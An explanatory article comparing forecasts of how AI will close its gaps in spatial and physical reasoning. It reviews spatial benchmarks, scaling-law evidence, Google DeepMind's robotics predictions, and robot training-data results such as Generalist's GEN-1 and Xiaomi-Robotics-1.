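# Competing forecasts of how AI will close its remaining gaps in spatial and physical reasoning

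## What the remaining gaps are and how they are measured

Spatial and physical reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, what they will do next and how to handle them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the subject covers multimodal models, which learn from text together with images, video or sound, and robots, which increasingly run on the same kind of model. The best multimodal models of late 2026 cope with advanced mathematics and long software projects, but people are still better at working out a layout from video, and robots still fail at many chores that a child can do. Researchers and companies broadly agree on this but disagree about what will close the remaining gaps and when.

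Part of the disagreement comes from treating several gaps as one. The spatial reasoning gap is the difference between AI and people in answering questions about position, distance, viewpoint, layout and shape. For example, someone who has walked through a friend's flat once can point towards the bathroom from the sofa. The physical reasoning gap is the difference between AI and people in predicting how objects behave and in acting on them successfully, such as knowing that a glass standing half over the edge of a table will fall, and catching it. Prediction and action need separate measurement because a model may predict the fall without having a hand to catch the glass, and a factory arm can move glasses all day without being able to answer questions about them.

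### Questions about space

Researchers measure the spatial gap with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Scores depend heavily on the format in which the model receives the scene.

Spatial tests are easiest in text form, where object positions are given as numbers and the model doesn't have to find the objects itself. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* presents 80 text questions of the kind that come up when developing games and augmented-reality software. One requires the model to return the vector that points to a character's left. All sixteen models in Snap's 2026 run got this question wrong, mostly by reversing a sign or the order of a multiplication, but the leading models answered nearly all the others correctly.

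Photographs lack that help. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 questions about cluttered everyday scenes. The average image contains about 21 objects, more than half of them partly hidden. A question might ask which object is to the left of a second one that is behind a third, with four answers to choose from.

Tests that use video also require memory. *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a first-person tour of a simulated home, then one still image from a spot that the tour never passed through. The model must then give the direction of an armchair that is not in the image. To do this, it has to recognise where the image was taken, recall where the tour showed the armchair and work out the angle between the two. Each answer is scored by the share of three tolerances (15, 30 and 45 degrees) that it meets, so an answer 20 degrees off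 earns two thirds of a point. The benchmark averages twelve such tasks into one figure, on which random guessing gets 20.

*Clinical3D-Bench* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter, ten-second clips of a simulated hospital room, with questions such as whether a transport bed could get past the equipment to a given point. *MindTopo* (2026) poses problems about enclosure, separation, order and knots that require no measurement.

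| Test | Published | What the model has to go on | Best model without special training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | 2026 | Text and coordinates | GPT-5.5, 93.8% | Not reported |
| SpatiaLab, by Wasi and colleagues | February 2026 | Photographs | InternVL3.5-72B, 54.93% | 87.57% |
| GST-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | August 2026 | Video tour of a simulated home | Gemini 3 Pro, 42.68 | 79.08 |
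| *MindTopo*, easy level | September 2026 | Topological problems | GPT-6 Astra, 76.33% on reasoning, 81.87% on planning | 94.23% and 99.87% |
| Clinical3D-Bench, by Bai and colleagues | November 2026 | Ten-second video of a hospital room | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 53.6% | 79.0% (physicians) |

These results overstate humans' lead over current AI because they come from older models. SpatiaLab's scores come from 2025 models, and the strongest models in GST-Bench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, also date from 2025. Bai and colleagues left out the flagship models. The newest system in the table is GPT-6 Astra, which is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

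*S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models, which gives a rough idea of how much scores might change in a year. On ReVSI, a test built on videos of rooms, Gemini 3 Pro scores 60.9 and GPT-6 scores 84.2. On MMSI-Bench, which uses several photographs of one scene, they score 45.2 and 71.0. If GST-Bench scores rose by a similar amount, a current model would score in the high sixties, well above the published 42.68 but still below people. This is a guess by analogy, and GST-Bench scores may well be harder to raise, because the test excludes every question that a single video frame could answer.

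The remaining spatial gap seems to lie mostly in combining views. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the tour and replaced the still image with one that showed the armchair, Gemini 3 Pro's score on direction rose from 22.11 to 61.20. The model could read a direction from one picture but could not work it out across many. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. From its internal states they could recover the three-dimensional position of 61% of the points in the first photograph of a scene, but only 11% of the points in the other photographs when those had to be placed on the same map as the first.

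Changing viewpoint is a related weakness. Bai and colleagues asked models whether an object lay to the left or right of a patient in a named bed. Guessing would get half of these right, but 27 of 32 open models scored below 40%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models were answering from the camera's viewpoint instead of the patient's. Stronger models also have trouble with this. In tests by Fu and colleagues in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on MindCube, which tests the ability to form a mental model of a scene from a few views, but 57% on ViewSpatial-Bench, which tests the ability to work out how things look from someone else's position. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had almost exactly the same scores.

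Models also struggle with scale. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn several photographs into a map of where each object is. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% on relative layout but 58.7% on real sizes and distances. For example, it is more reliable at placing a lamp to the left of a bed than at judging whether the two are two or three metres apart. When asked to plan a walking route from the photographs, it succeeded 30.3% of the time. Giving models the correct map in place of their own raised success by 55 to 70 percentage points, so most failures came from errors in the map rather than in the planning.

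Human performance is an imperfect standard for measuring these gaps. In GST-Bench, people scored 41.5 on estimating distances, level with the best model. In *KilometerVision* (2026), which uses video of much larger spaces, eighteen participants averaged 71.3%, and their most common mistake was failing to notice that a route had looped back on itself.

### Predicting what objects will do

In the least demanding test of prediction, the model is told what moves and has to work out only the consequences. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a still image, states how many centimetres an object moves, and includes questions such as which other object it will then be closest to. In November 2026, on real photographs of tabletops, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.9%, against 77.2% for people. SpatiaLab's wide human lead on photographs is therefore a poor guide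 to what current models can do with a single clear image.

Liu and colleagues found that people outscored models in simulated homes, 64.2% to 60.2%. That lead is weak evidence because it rests on only 120 human answers, so chance alone could shift the human score by almost nine points either way. The models' lead on real photographs is too large for chance to explain.

FlowBench requires little knowledge of physics because the question supplies the motion. In tests of intuitive physics, the everyday knowledge that solid things do not pass through each other or vanish, the model has to work out for itself how objects can move. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes two tests designed to guard against correct answers reached by luck or shortcuts. IntPhys 2 contrasts possible events with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. MVP pairs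 two nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite answers, and a model has to get both right, which would happen one time in four by guessing.

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) gave current models a harder test. Each model saw a video cut off before its outcome and chose among several endings, some of which differed only in degree, such as whether an object stops short of a mark or exactly at it. Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 58.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, 46.7%. These figures compare models with each other and do not show how much better people do.

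Progress has been slow on predicting the ending. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about ten points higher than the earlier Opus 4.6 on that task, compared with a rise from 52% to 90.7% on putting shuffled frames back in order. GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse at prediction than the older GPT-5.2.

### Acting on objects

Robots have no shared standard test, and most researchers report results as a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. That rate depends on what counts as success. The route-planning test by Wu and colleagues has an unusually clear rule that a path must end within one metre of the target and avoid collisions. A criterion like "the towel is folded" gives evaluators far more room to judge generously.

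Small samples also make success rates imprecise. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts has a measured success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. Long chores fail more often than their individual steps do. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, and a failed step ruins the job, the whole job works about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

The best measure of a robot's speed is the number of jobs it finishes per hour, including time lost to failures and resets. This allows a meaningful comparison with a person doing the same job, which a video played at four times normal speed does not.

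Human intervention means any time a person rights a fallen object, restarts the robot or controls it remotely (teleoperation). If a robot tried to clear thirty tables an hour and succeeded with 90% of them, a person would have to deal with the other three. At five minutes each, that would take 15 minutes of the person's time every hour, which the success rate alone doesn't show. Readers can tell very little about whether a robot saves work from a report that omits both speed and intervention.

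### The vocabulary of the forecasts

Nearly all the systems in dispute begin with pretraining, which is long, broad training on a large mixed dataset. A smaller round of task-specific training often follows, and it can raise scores a good deal. Zhang and colleagues took a small open model that scored 25.89 on GST-Bench and trained it on similar questions about other simulated scenes. Its score rose to 53.52, above every general model they tested.

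A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot movements. A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually given an action, so a robot could in principle simulate a movement before making it. Some world models predict the pixels of the next image, while a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract description of what comes next.

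Transfer is success with places, objects, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from training. Researchers call performance zero-shot when the system had no training at all on the thing being tested. Readers need to know what was new to interpret a zero-shot result, because picking up a familiar cup in a new kitchen is much easier than ironing with no training on that task.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates error or success to the amount of data, model size or computing power. A common form is

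error = c + a × N^(−b)

where N is the amount of data, and researchers estimate a, b and c from a series of smaller experiments. The exponent b sets the price of progress. With b at 0.5, halving the removable part of the error takes four times as much data; with b at 0.1 it takes about a thousand times as much. The constant c is the error that no amount of the same data will remove. Much of the argument over the gaps amounts to a disagreement about b and c for physical skills.

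Five forecasts compete:

- The multimodal-scaling forecast expects larger multimodal models, with more data and computing power behind them, to close the gaps.
- The interaction-data forecast holds that the missing ingredient is recorded physical work, by robots or by people.
- The simulation forecast expects practice in virtual worlds to supply what is too slow or costly to record in real ones.
- The predictive-architecture forecast holds that current designs will fall short however large they grow, and that world models such as JEPA will be needed.
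- The slower forecast expects all of these routes to take much longer than their backers say.

A forecast can be checked if it gives a date, a threshold and a named test, as in "By the end of 2027 a general multimodal model will score at least 79 on GST-Bench." "Home robots will soon be useful" can't be checked because it gives none of these.

Forecasts should specify the benchmark version more carefully than they usually do. *Space-X* (2026) reports a score of 53.09 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on VSI, a set of questions about videos of rooms. Gong and colleagues report 77.0 for the same model on ReVSI, a reworked version of that benchmark. *ReVSI* (2026) replaced the original's automatically generated room outlines with hand-drawn ones, for example. A forecast of "70% on room video by the end of 2026" would have come true on ReVSI and failed on VSI. Gong and colleagues also raised the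 model's ReVSI score to 90.5 by giving it a kit of measuring tools, so a forecast should say whether tools are allowed. A forecast about a robot needs even more detail, including which homes and objects are new to it, how fast it must work, and how often a person may step in.

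## The forecast that larger multimodal models will close the gaps

Language models learned translation, arithmetic and programming without a separate design for each, as companies made them larger and trained them on more data. Proponents of the multimodal-scaling forecast expect spatial reasoning to improve the same way, because they think current models misjudge layouts for much the same reason that earlier ones got sums wrong.

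The forecast extends to robots because builders usually make a VLA by taking a multimodal model that already recognises objects such as cups and training it further to output movements. If the underlying model gets better at judging where a cup is, the robot should improve too, without anyone recording more demonstrations with cups. This transfer is an assumption and needs its own tests. Most of the evidence for the forecast concerns the spatial gap.

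### What Google DeepMind has predicted

Google DeepMind is the most prominent proponent of this forecast. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants the company's multimodal model, Gemini, to act as a sort of operating system for robots, according to Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025).

Hassabis does not expect scale alone to be enough, though. In January 2026 he gave even odds that transformers, the design behind nearly all large models, would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with every human cognitive ability. He thought up to a handful of further breakthroughs might be needed, possibly including world models. In the same Bloomberg interview, he rejected the researcher Yann LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end. These remarks come from an unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than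 the Industrial Age* (2026). In May, Semafor reported his view that text-to-video models could be the key to general-purpose robotics. A forecast that relies on scale plus a few inventions is more plausible than one that relies on scale alone, but it is also harder to refute, because almost any success would fit it.

His dated forecasts are about robots. In April 2025 he told CBS News that robotics would have "a breakthrough moment in the next couple of years", with demonstrations of robots that "can start really doing useful things". He used nearly the same words that November. In January 2026 he put the breakthrough 18 months to two years away. In another interview that month, which Stellar Moments also summarised, he said he expected significant progress in Gemini-powered robotics within 12 to 18 months.

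None of these forecasts has reached its deadline. Taken literally, the April 2025 forecast has a deadline of about April 2027, and the January 2026 forecast has one between July 2027 and January 2028. The expected date therefore slipped by three to nine months in the nine months between the two forecasts.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a humanoid's whole body and lets several robots work as a team (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged. The November successor was meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety, and Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The April 2025 forecast required only demonstrations, so a lenient judge could already mark it correct.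 A stricter judge would want success rates, speeds and intervention rates, which the forecast does not mention.

The forecasts don't include a spatial test or a target score. Hassabis's January 2026 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 is the closest thing to a date for closing the spatial gap, since his definition of AGI includes spatial reasoning.

He also listed three obstacles for robots: algorithms that need too much data, hands that fall far short of human ones, and a shortage of physical data. A larger multimodal model might help with the first, and perhaps with the third if it can learn from video, but it won't improve the hands.

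### The record since GPT-5

Models have improved quickly at spatial questions. A useful starting point is August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, ran it and its rivals on eight spatial benchmarks. To make the tests comparable, they adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

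On this scale guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper earns 100. GPT-5 averaged 43 and people 86.

GPT-5 was already close to people on some tests of estimating sizes and of saying where objects stand relative to one another. Cai and colleagues found it weak in four other categories:

- Perspective-taking means working out how a scene looks from somewhere else. On one benchmark, GPT-5 trailed people by as much as 80 points on tasks of this kind.
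- Mental reconstruction means inferring an object's full shape from a few views. GPT-5 did worse than guessing at rotating three-dimensional shapes.
- Deformation and assembly includes folding a flat pattern into a cube.
- Comprehensive reasoning combines several skills with memory, as in planning a route or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden.

The table follows two of those benchmarks, MMSI-Bench and MindCube, through later models and adds ViewSpatial-Bench, a separate test of perspective-taking.

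| Test | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | GPT-6 models (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI-Bench (several photographs of a scene) | 41.8% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 97.2% |
| MindCube (a scene from a few views) | 56.3% | 70.9% | 84% | 94.5% |
| ViewSpatial-Bench (someone else's viewpoint) | 45.6% | 50.4% | 57% | Not reported |

The GPT-6 figures come from other teams (S-Agent 2.0 for MMSI-Bench, Fu and colleagues for the other two), so differences in procedure may explain a few points. They can't explain most of the rise on MMSI-Bench, where the gap between models and people has fallen from 55 points to 26. If that pace held, a model would match people on MMSI-Bench in late 2027 or early 2028. I expect it to take longer because the remaining questions are presumably harder.

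Perspective-taking has therefore improved, but unevenly. It was still the models' weakest area in *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026), where the best model trailed people by 51 points on the perspective task. Overall, GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 and people scored 87.8.

The other categories are harder to track. Comprehensive reasoning has probably improved, since scores have risen on MMSI-Bench, which includes it, and on room videos. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50% on one task from SpatialViz, a benchmark of mental rotation, folding and similar puzzles. The previous best in the original SpatialViz study was 36%, and people scored 79%. For deformation, the nearest recent evidence is *MindTopo*, which includes knot problems, but it has no GPT-5 score to compare with GPT-6 Astra's.

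### How much of the improvement comes from size

Higher scores from newer models don't show that size caused the improvement, because developers also change the training data and let the models reason for longer. Comparing small and large models from the same family is more informative, because developers train them in similar ways.

The GPT-5 evaluation includes one such comparison, between versions of the open model InternVL3 with 8 billion and 78 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The larger version had the better average across the eight benchmarks, 26.1 against 20.1 on the adjusted scale. But the nearly tenfold increase in size brought almost no improvement on the two tests that depend most on combining views. The larger version scored 6.3 against 6.0 on MMSI-Bench and did slightly worse than the smaller one on MindCube.

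Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, broke the problem into smaller skills. They tested 43 models on 51 kinds of task, though their scaling curves cover only four families of open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. They scored answers with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results for InternVL3 show how differently the skills respond to size:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 38 billion | GPT-5 | People |
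|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which object is on the left | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Find the odd car among four photographs | −0.10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Say whether an object moved left or right | 0.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pick the photograph taken from another side of the table | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Say which way a person turned, from that person's own viewpoint | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

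Results like the second row encourage people who believe in scale. The smallest model can't do the task at all and the 8-billion-parameter model does it almost perfectly, so anyone who had tested only small models would have wrongly concluded that the design couldn't do it. By the same logic, the skill in the fourth row, where performance stays flat, might improve sharply only beyond 38 billion parameters.

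The last row is worse for the forecast, because larger versions of InternVL3 more consistently made the mistake of answering from the camera's viewpoint when the question asked for the person's. GPT-5 largely avoided this mistake, but OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or different training was responsible.

### What pictures add

The multimodal part of the forecast also depends on the idea that images teach a model something about space that text does not. In October 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *More Than Seeing* with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed.

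They trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each word or image patch). One model in each pair trained on web pages and documents with their images. The other trained on the same documents in the same order, with blank filler of equal length replacing each image. The amount of training and the settings also matched.

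The researchers then gave both models spatial problems in text alone. Tasks in the 15 benchmarks included following a route, locating an object in a described scene and planning how to stack blocks into a tower. The average score with images rose from 15.4% for the smallest model to 44.3% for the largest. With blanks instead, it rose from 15.1% to 39.9%.

Most of the improvement therefore came without images. The blank-trained models gained about 25 points as they grew, and the image-trained ones gained about 29. The advantage from images didn't increase steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, about 1.2 at two of the larger sizes and 4.4 at the largest. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of that variation may be chance.

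Images helped most consistently on tasks where the model had to keep track of an arrangement as it changed. Averaged over the training of the largest model, they added 5.2 points in planning, 3.0 in navigation and 2.9 in locating objects. The average benefit was close to zero for geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense (tested by choosing the better of two ways to do an everyday job). Physical common sense improved a great deal as models got larger, but the improvement apparently came from text.

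Block-stacking performance also jumped only at the largest model sizes. No image-trained model with up to 590 million parameters succeeded with a tower of five or more blocks. At 874 million the success rate was 0.8%, and at 3 billion it was 16.6%, against 13.0% for the largest model trained on blanks. Even then, the image-trained model often tried to pick up a block that it had just covered with another. It was better at working out the target arrangement than at following the rules for moving the blocks.

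Another result from Wu and colleagues favours the forecast. Within the range they tested, larger models benefited more from images when predicting the accompanying text. Removing the images raised the error by about 3% at the smallest computing budget and 8% at the largest. The fitted curve has an exponent of about 0.256, so ten times the computing power increases the benefit from images by a factor of about 1.8 (10^0.256).

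These results can't establish how models will perform on video. Still images don't show motion, and they don't test whether a model can remember a room it left a minute ago, which is the ability in which current models trail people most. The models in this study also didn't choose or carry out physical movements. The questions were in text, so they tested spatial reasoning in the format that leading models already handle best.

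### Eight million spatial questions

If models learn about space slowly from ordinary web data, developers can make better data. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company SenseTime did this with SenseNova-SI. The researchers gathered about 4 million existing questions and generated 4.5 million more, largely from annotated 3D scans of real rooms. Many of the new questions covered perspective-taking, which earlier collections had neglected. They then trained several existing open models on the mix without changing the models' design.

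| Test | InternVL3-8B before | After training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 56.3 |
| VSI-Bench (room videos) | 42.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | 38.7 | 54.7 | 45.6 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
| 3DSR (3D relations in photographs) | 44.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| BLINK (basic visual perception) | 53.5 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| SITE (mixed, from over 30 datasets) | 41.1 | 47.7 | 61.9 |
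| EmbSpatial (first-person scenes) | 76.3 | 72.0 | 81.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 on four of the eight tests after about three days of training. The clearest gain was in perspective-taking, GPT-5's weak point. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 improved about as much as the larger one in measuring and relative position, but far less in changing viewpoint. Cai and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn that skill robustly. The same training raised its MindCube score by only 4 points, compared with 44 for the larger model, although it gained slightly more than the larger one on ViewSpatial-Bench. Some viewpoint questions may therefore need both a large enough model and the right data, which would also explain why increasing size alone helped so little with them.

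Cai and colleagues set records by scaling up their data, but the gains shrank as the data grew. They concluded that "data scaling alone is unlikely to achieve human-level spatial intelligence", though they left open whether a much larger dataset would bring another jump.

Longer reasoning, which has helped AI a lot in mathematics, gave mixed results on spatial tasks. When Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3 to write out its steps before answering questions about relative direction, it scored between 17% and 32%, depending on the style of the steps, compared with 41% when it was trained on answers alone. But in SPINBench, written reasoning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's kappa by an average of 0.22, with the largest gains in perspective-taking. Two smaller models gained much less.

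### Are the models learning space or learning the tests?

Critics can object that SenseNova-SI was trained on material too close to the tests. Its training mix includes MindCube's own training questions and VSI-590K, a collection made for training models on spatial video, and the two largest gains in the table are on MindCube and VSI-Bench. On SITE, which draws from over 30 datasets and which Cai and colleagues chose as a check on generalisation, the gain was under 7 points. On EmbSpatial the model got worse. A general improvement in spatial skill should have been spread more evenly. In *Show, Don't Tell*, too, the specialised spatial models were good at some skills and poor at others.

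Cai and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran several checks. The MindCube training and test questions don't overlap. When they reordered the answer options and required a correct choice in every order, SenseNova-SI's MindCube score fell from 85.6 to 75.6, while that of an earlier model trained on MindCube fell from 51.7 to 23.1. Removing the VSI-Bench questions that a model can answer from the text alone lowered SenseNova-SI's score by about 6 points and a rival spatial model's by 8.

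Their most revealing check was to remove the images from MindCube. The earlier MindCube-trained model scored 50.7 without them, almost the same as with them, so it was hardly using the images. SenseNova-SI's score fell to 52.5, which shows that it does use them.

But guessing scores only 33 on that test, so SenseNova-SI had also learned a good deal about which answers tend to be right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.7 without images and 70.9 with them. Images raised SenseNova-SI's score by 33 points and Gemini's by 31, so most of SenseNova-SI's 15-point lead was present without them. The comparison is rough, because a model may answer a question differently when it has the images, but it suggests that the headline score overstates the benefit of the special training.

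The stronger part of the reply is the evidence of transfer. In separate experiments, Cai and colleagues trained a model on a single task, matching first-person views to views from an outside camera, and it improved at finding paths through mazes. SenseNova-SI also gained 15 points on MMSI-Bench, where experts wrote the questions by hand instead of generating them from templates. That gain is hard to explain by familiarity with the wording.

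The objection is harder to check for general models because their developers don't disclose the training data. New benchmarks help, since a model's training data is unlikely to include questions first published after it was trained. On the newest benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra beat people on FlowBench's photographs but trailed them on *MindTopo*.

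## The forecast that recorded robot work will close the gaps

A multimodal model can learn from the web what an egg looks like, but the web contains very little about how hard to grip one. The interaction-data forecast starts from this shortage. Language models learned from trillions of words people had already written, while robots have no comparable data on how people handle objects, as Ars Technica noted in *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Backers of the forecast expect robots to improve as predictably as language models did, once enough physical work has been recorded.

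People who make this forecast don't expect to record every task in advance. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that a company needs only enough data to make its robots useful at something. The robots would then produce more data as they worked, and they could learn from their mistakes because a badly folded T-shirt is easy to spot. Levine also expects robots to combine skills in new ways. One of his company's laundry robots picked up two shirts by accident and threw the second back in the bin, which surprised the people who had trained it.

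Levine said he didn't know how much data robots would eventually need. He estimated that his company's collection was between a tenth and a hundredth the size of the datasets used to train multimodal models.

### How people record physical work

The older method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot's arms through a job while the robot records its camera images and its own movements. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports 338 hours of teleoperation for taking apart Lego models and 400 hours for folding towels. Operators also tend to move slowly, because they can't feel what the robot is touching and the controls lag.

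Some companies now record this work without a robot. A person holds or wears a pair of grippers like a robot's, with cameras attached, and uses them to do the job. The equipment records video and the path of each gripper. It can be used in kitchens, shops and factories that have no robot, and people can work at closer to their normal speed.

But a person holding a gripper moves differently from a robot arm. Xiaomi's engineers reduce the mismatch by recording each movement relative to the gripper's current position and by aligning the axes on all their devices. Moving ten centimetres forward then produces the same numbers on a handheld gripper as on a robot.

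### How a VLA learns from the recordings

Engineers usually turn a multimodal model into a VLA by attaching a smaller network that produces the movements. For each moment in a recording, the combined model receives the camera image, a description of the action and the position of the gripper, and predicts the next short stretch of movement. The training software compares this prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

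The descriptions used to require a lot of human labour. For its later model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, Xiaomi cut over 100,000 hours of recordings into clips of equal length and used another AI model to describe what changed in each one. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), this took about two weeks.

Xiaomi then adapted the model to real robots in a second round of training, using about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 from its own robots. In this round, it also replaced descriptions of events with the kind of instruction a person would give, such as "put the cup in the sink".

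Researchers can measure progress by prediction error or by success rate. Prediction error is the distance between the movement the model predicts and the one the person made. It is easy to calculate because it requires no robot. Success rate is the share of attempts in which a robot finishes the job. A model with a low prediction error can still have a low success rate, because an error of a few millimetres may not matter while the arm is crossing the table but may knock the cup over when the gripper closes.

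### What ten times as much data buys

Both measures can follow a scaling law. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and fitted curves to those that reported success rates at several sizes of dataset. They used this form:

failure rate = (A / D)^α + E

This is the earlier scaling-law formula with different letters. The exponent is α instead of b, and the failures that more data can't remove are E instead of c. D is the amount of data, usually the number of demonstrations, and A is a constant that sets the scale.

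Across 131 curves, the average exponent was 0.276. At that exponent, ten times as much data cuts the removable failures by 47%, because 10^(−0.276) is about 0.53. Suppose a robot fails at 40 jobs in every 100 and E is zero. It would fail at 21 with ten times the data and at 11 with a hundred times the data. Reaching one failure in 100 would take about 640,000 times the original amount.

The exponent was lower for tasks absent from training:

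| Tasks | Average exponent | Fall in removable failures from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.276 | 47% | 12 times |
| Seen in training | 0.389 | 59% | 6 times |
| Not seen in training | 0.155 | 30% | 87 times |

These averages are rough because most of the underlying studies have only a few data points. The typical study covers only a tenfold range, so the 640,000 figure is an extrapolation far beyond the evidence. Sartor and Thompson also left out the 13% of curves on which more data didn't help or helped unusually fast.

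The variety of the data matters too. Sartor and Thompson cite work by Lin and colleagues, who varied the number of objects and environments in the training data and found exponents between 0.446 and 0.844. With those exponents, ten times as much variety removes between 64% and 86% of the removable failures. A company that records in a thousand homes should therefore do much better than one that records the same number of hours in a single laboratory.

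### GEN-0 and GEN-1

The American company Generalist has made the boldest claims for recorded work. In November 2025 it announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the scaling law L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where L is prediction error and D_c corresponds to A. The formula has no E, which implies that enough data could bring the error down to zero.

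Generalist ran the tests itself. It pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of data, then gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Prediction error fell on all 16 as pretraining data increased. Versions with more pretraining also completed more jobs in separate trials on real robots. The evaluators in those trials didn't know which version they were watching.

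Generalist also reported a minimum size for models that learn from this much data. Its 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the 6-billion and 7-billion versions kept improving and the largest did best, so the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters. Generalist measured prediction error on a single long task kept out of training, which doesn't directly show whether the models would complete more jobs.

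GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of recordings. That is about 57 years of continuous activity, still tiny beside the 100,000-year shortfall that some roboticists describe. None of the pretraining data came from robots, and Generalist then used only about one hour of robot data for each task. It reported an average success rate of 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the three tasks for which it published separate scores:

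| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are completed jobs, so they are more informative than a curve of prediction error. Generalist also showed long runs without human intervention, including 1,800 packed blocks, 200 folded boxes and 86 folded T-shirts. The block-packing run is impressive, since a robot with a 99% success rate would almost never pack 1,800 in a row. The T-shirt run is weaker evidence, because a robot with a 97% success rate would fold 86 in a row about one time in 14, and Generalist chose which runs to show.

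More data can't explain most of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The dataset nearly doubled, which would cut failures by about 16% at the average scaling exponent Sartor and Thompson found. Failures fell by 97%, from 36 in 100 to 1 in 100. More data alone could produce that drop only if the exponent were nearly 6, about twenty times the average.

Generalist also used more computing power and better training methods, and it added reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises and learns from its own successes and failures. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence likewise argue that robots need to learn from experience to get beyond what imitation can teach. GEN-1 is therefore good evidence that a model pretrained on human recordings can become very reliable at some jobs, but much weaker evidence that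 recording more hours will make it as reliable at the rest.

### Xiaomi-Robotics-1

Xiaomi's experiments, published in July 2026, isolate the effect of data better. The finished model learned from over 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, but the scaling experiments used only about 20,000 hours because of computing costs. Xiaomi trained versions of a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of those 20,000 hours. It then gave each version the same second round of training and tested it on a robot.

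The four test tasks were storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. All four had appeared in the second round of training, but the rooms and the particular objects were new. The average success rate was 26% with no gripper data, 53% with an eighth of the data and 75% with all of it.

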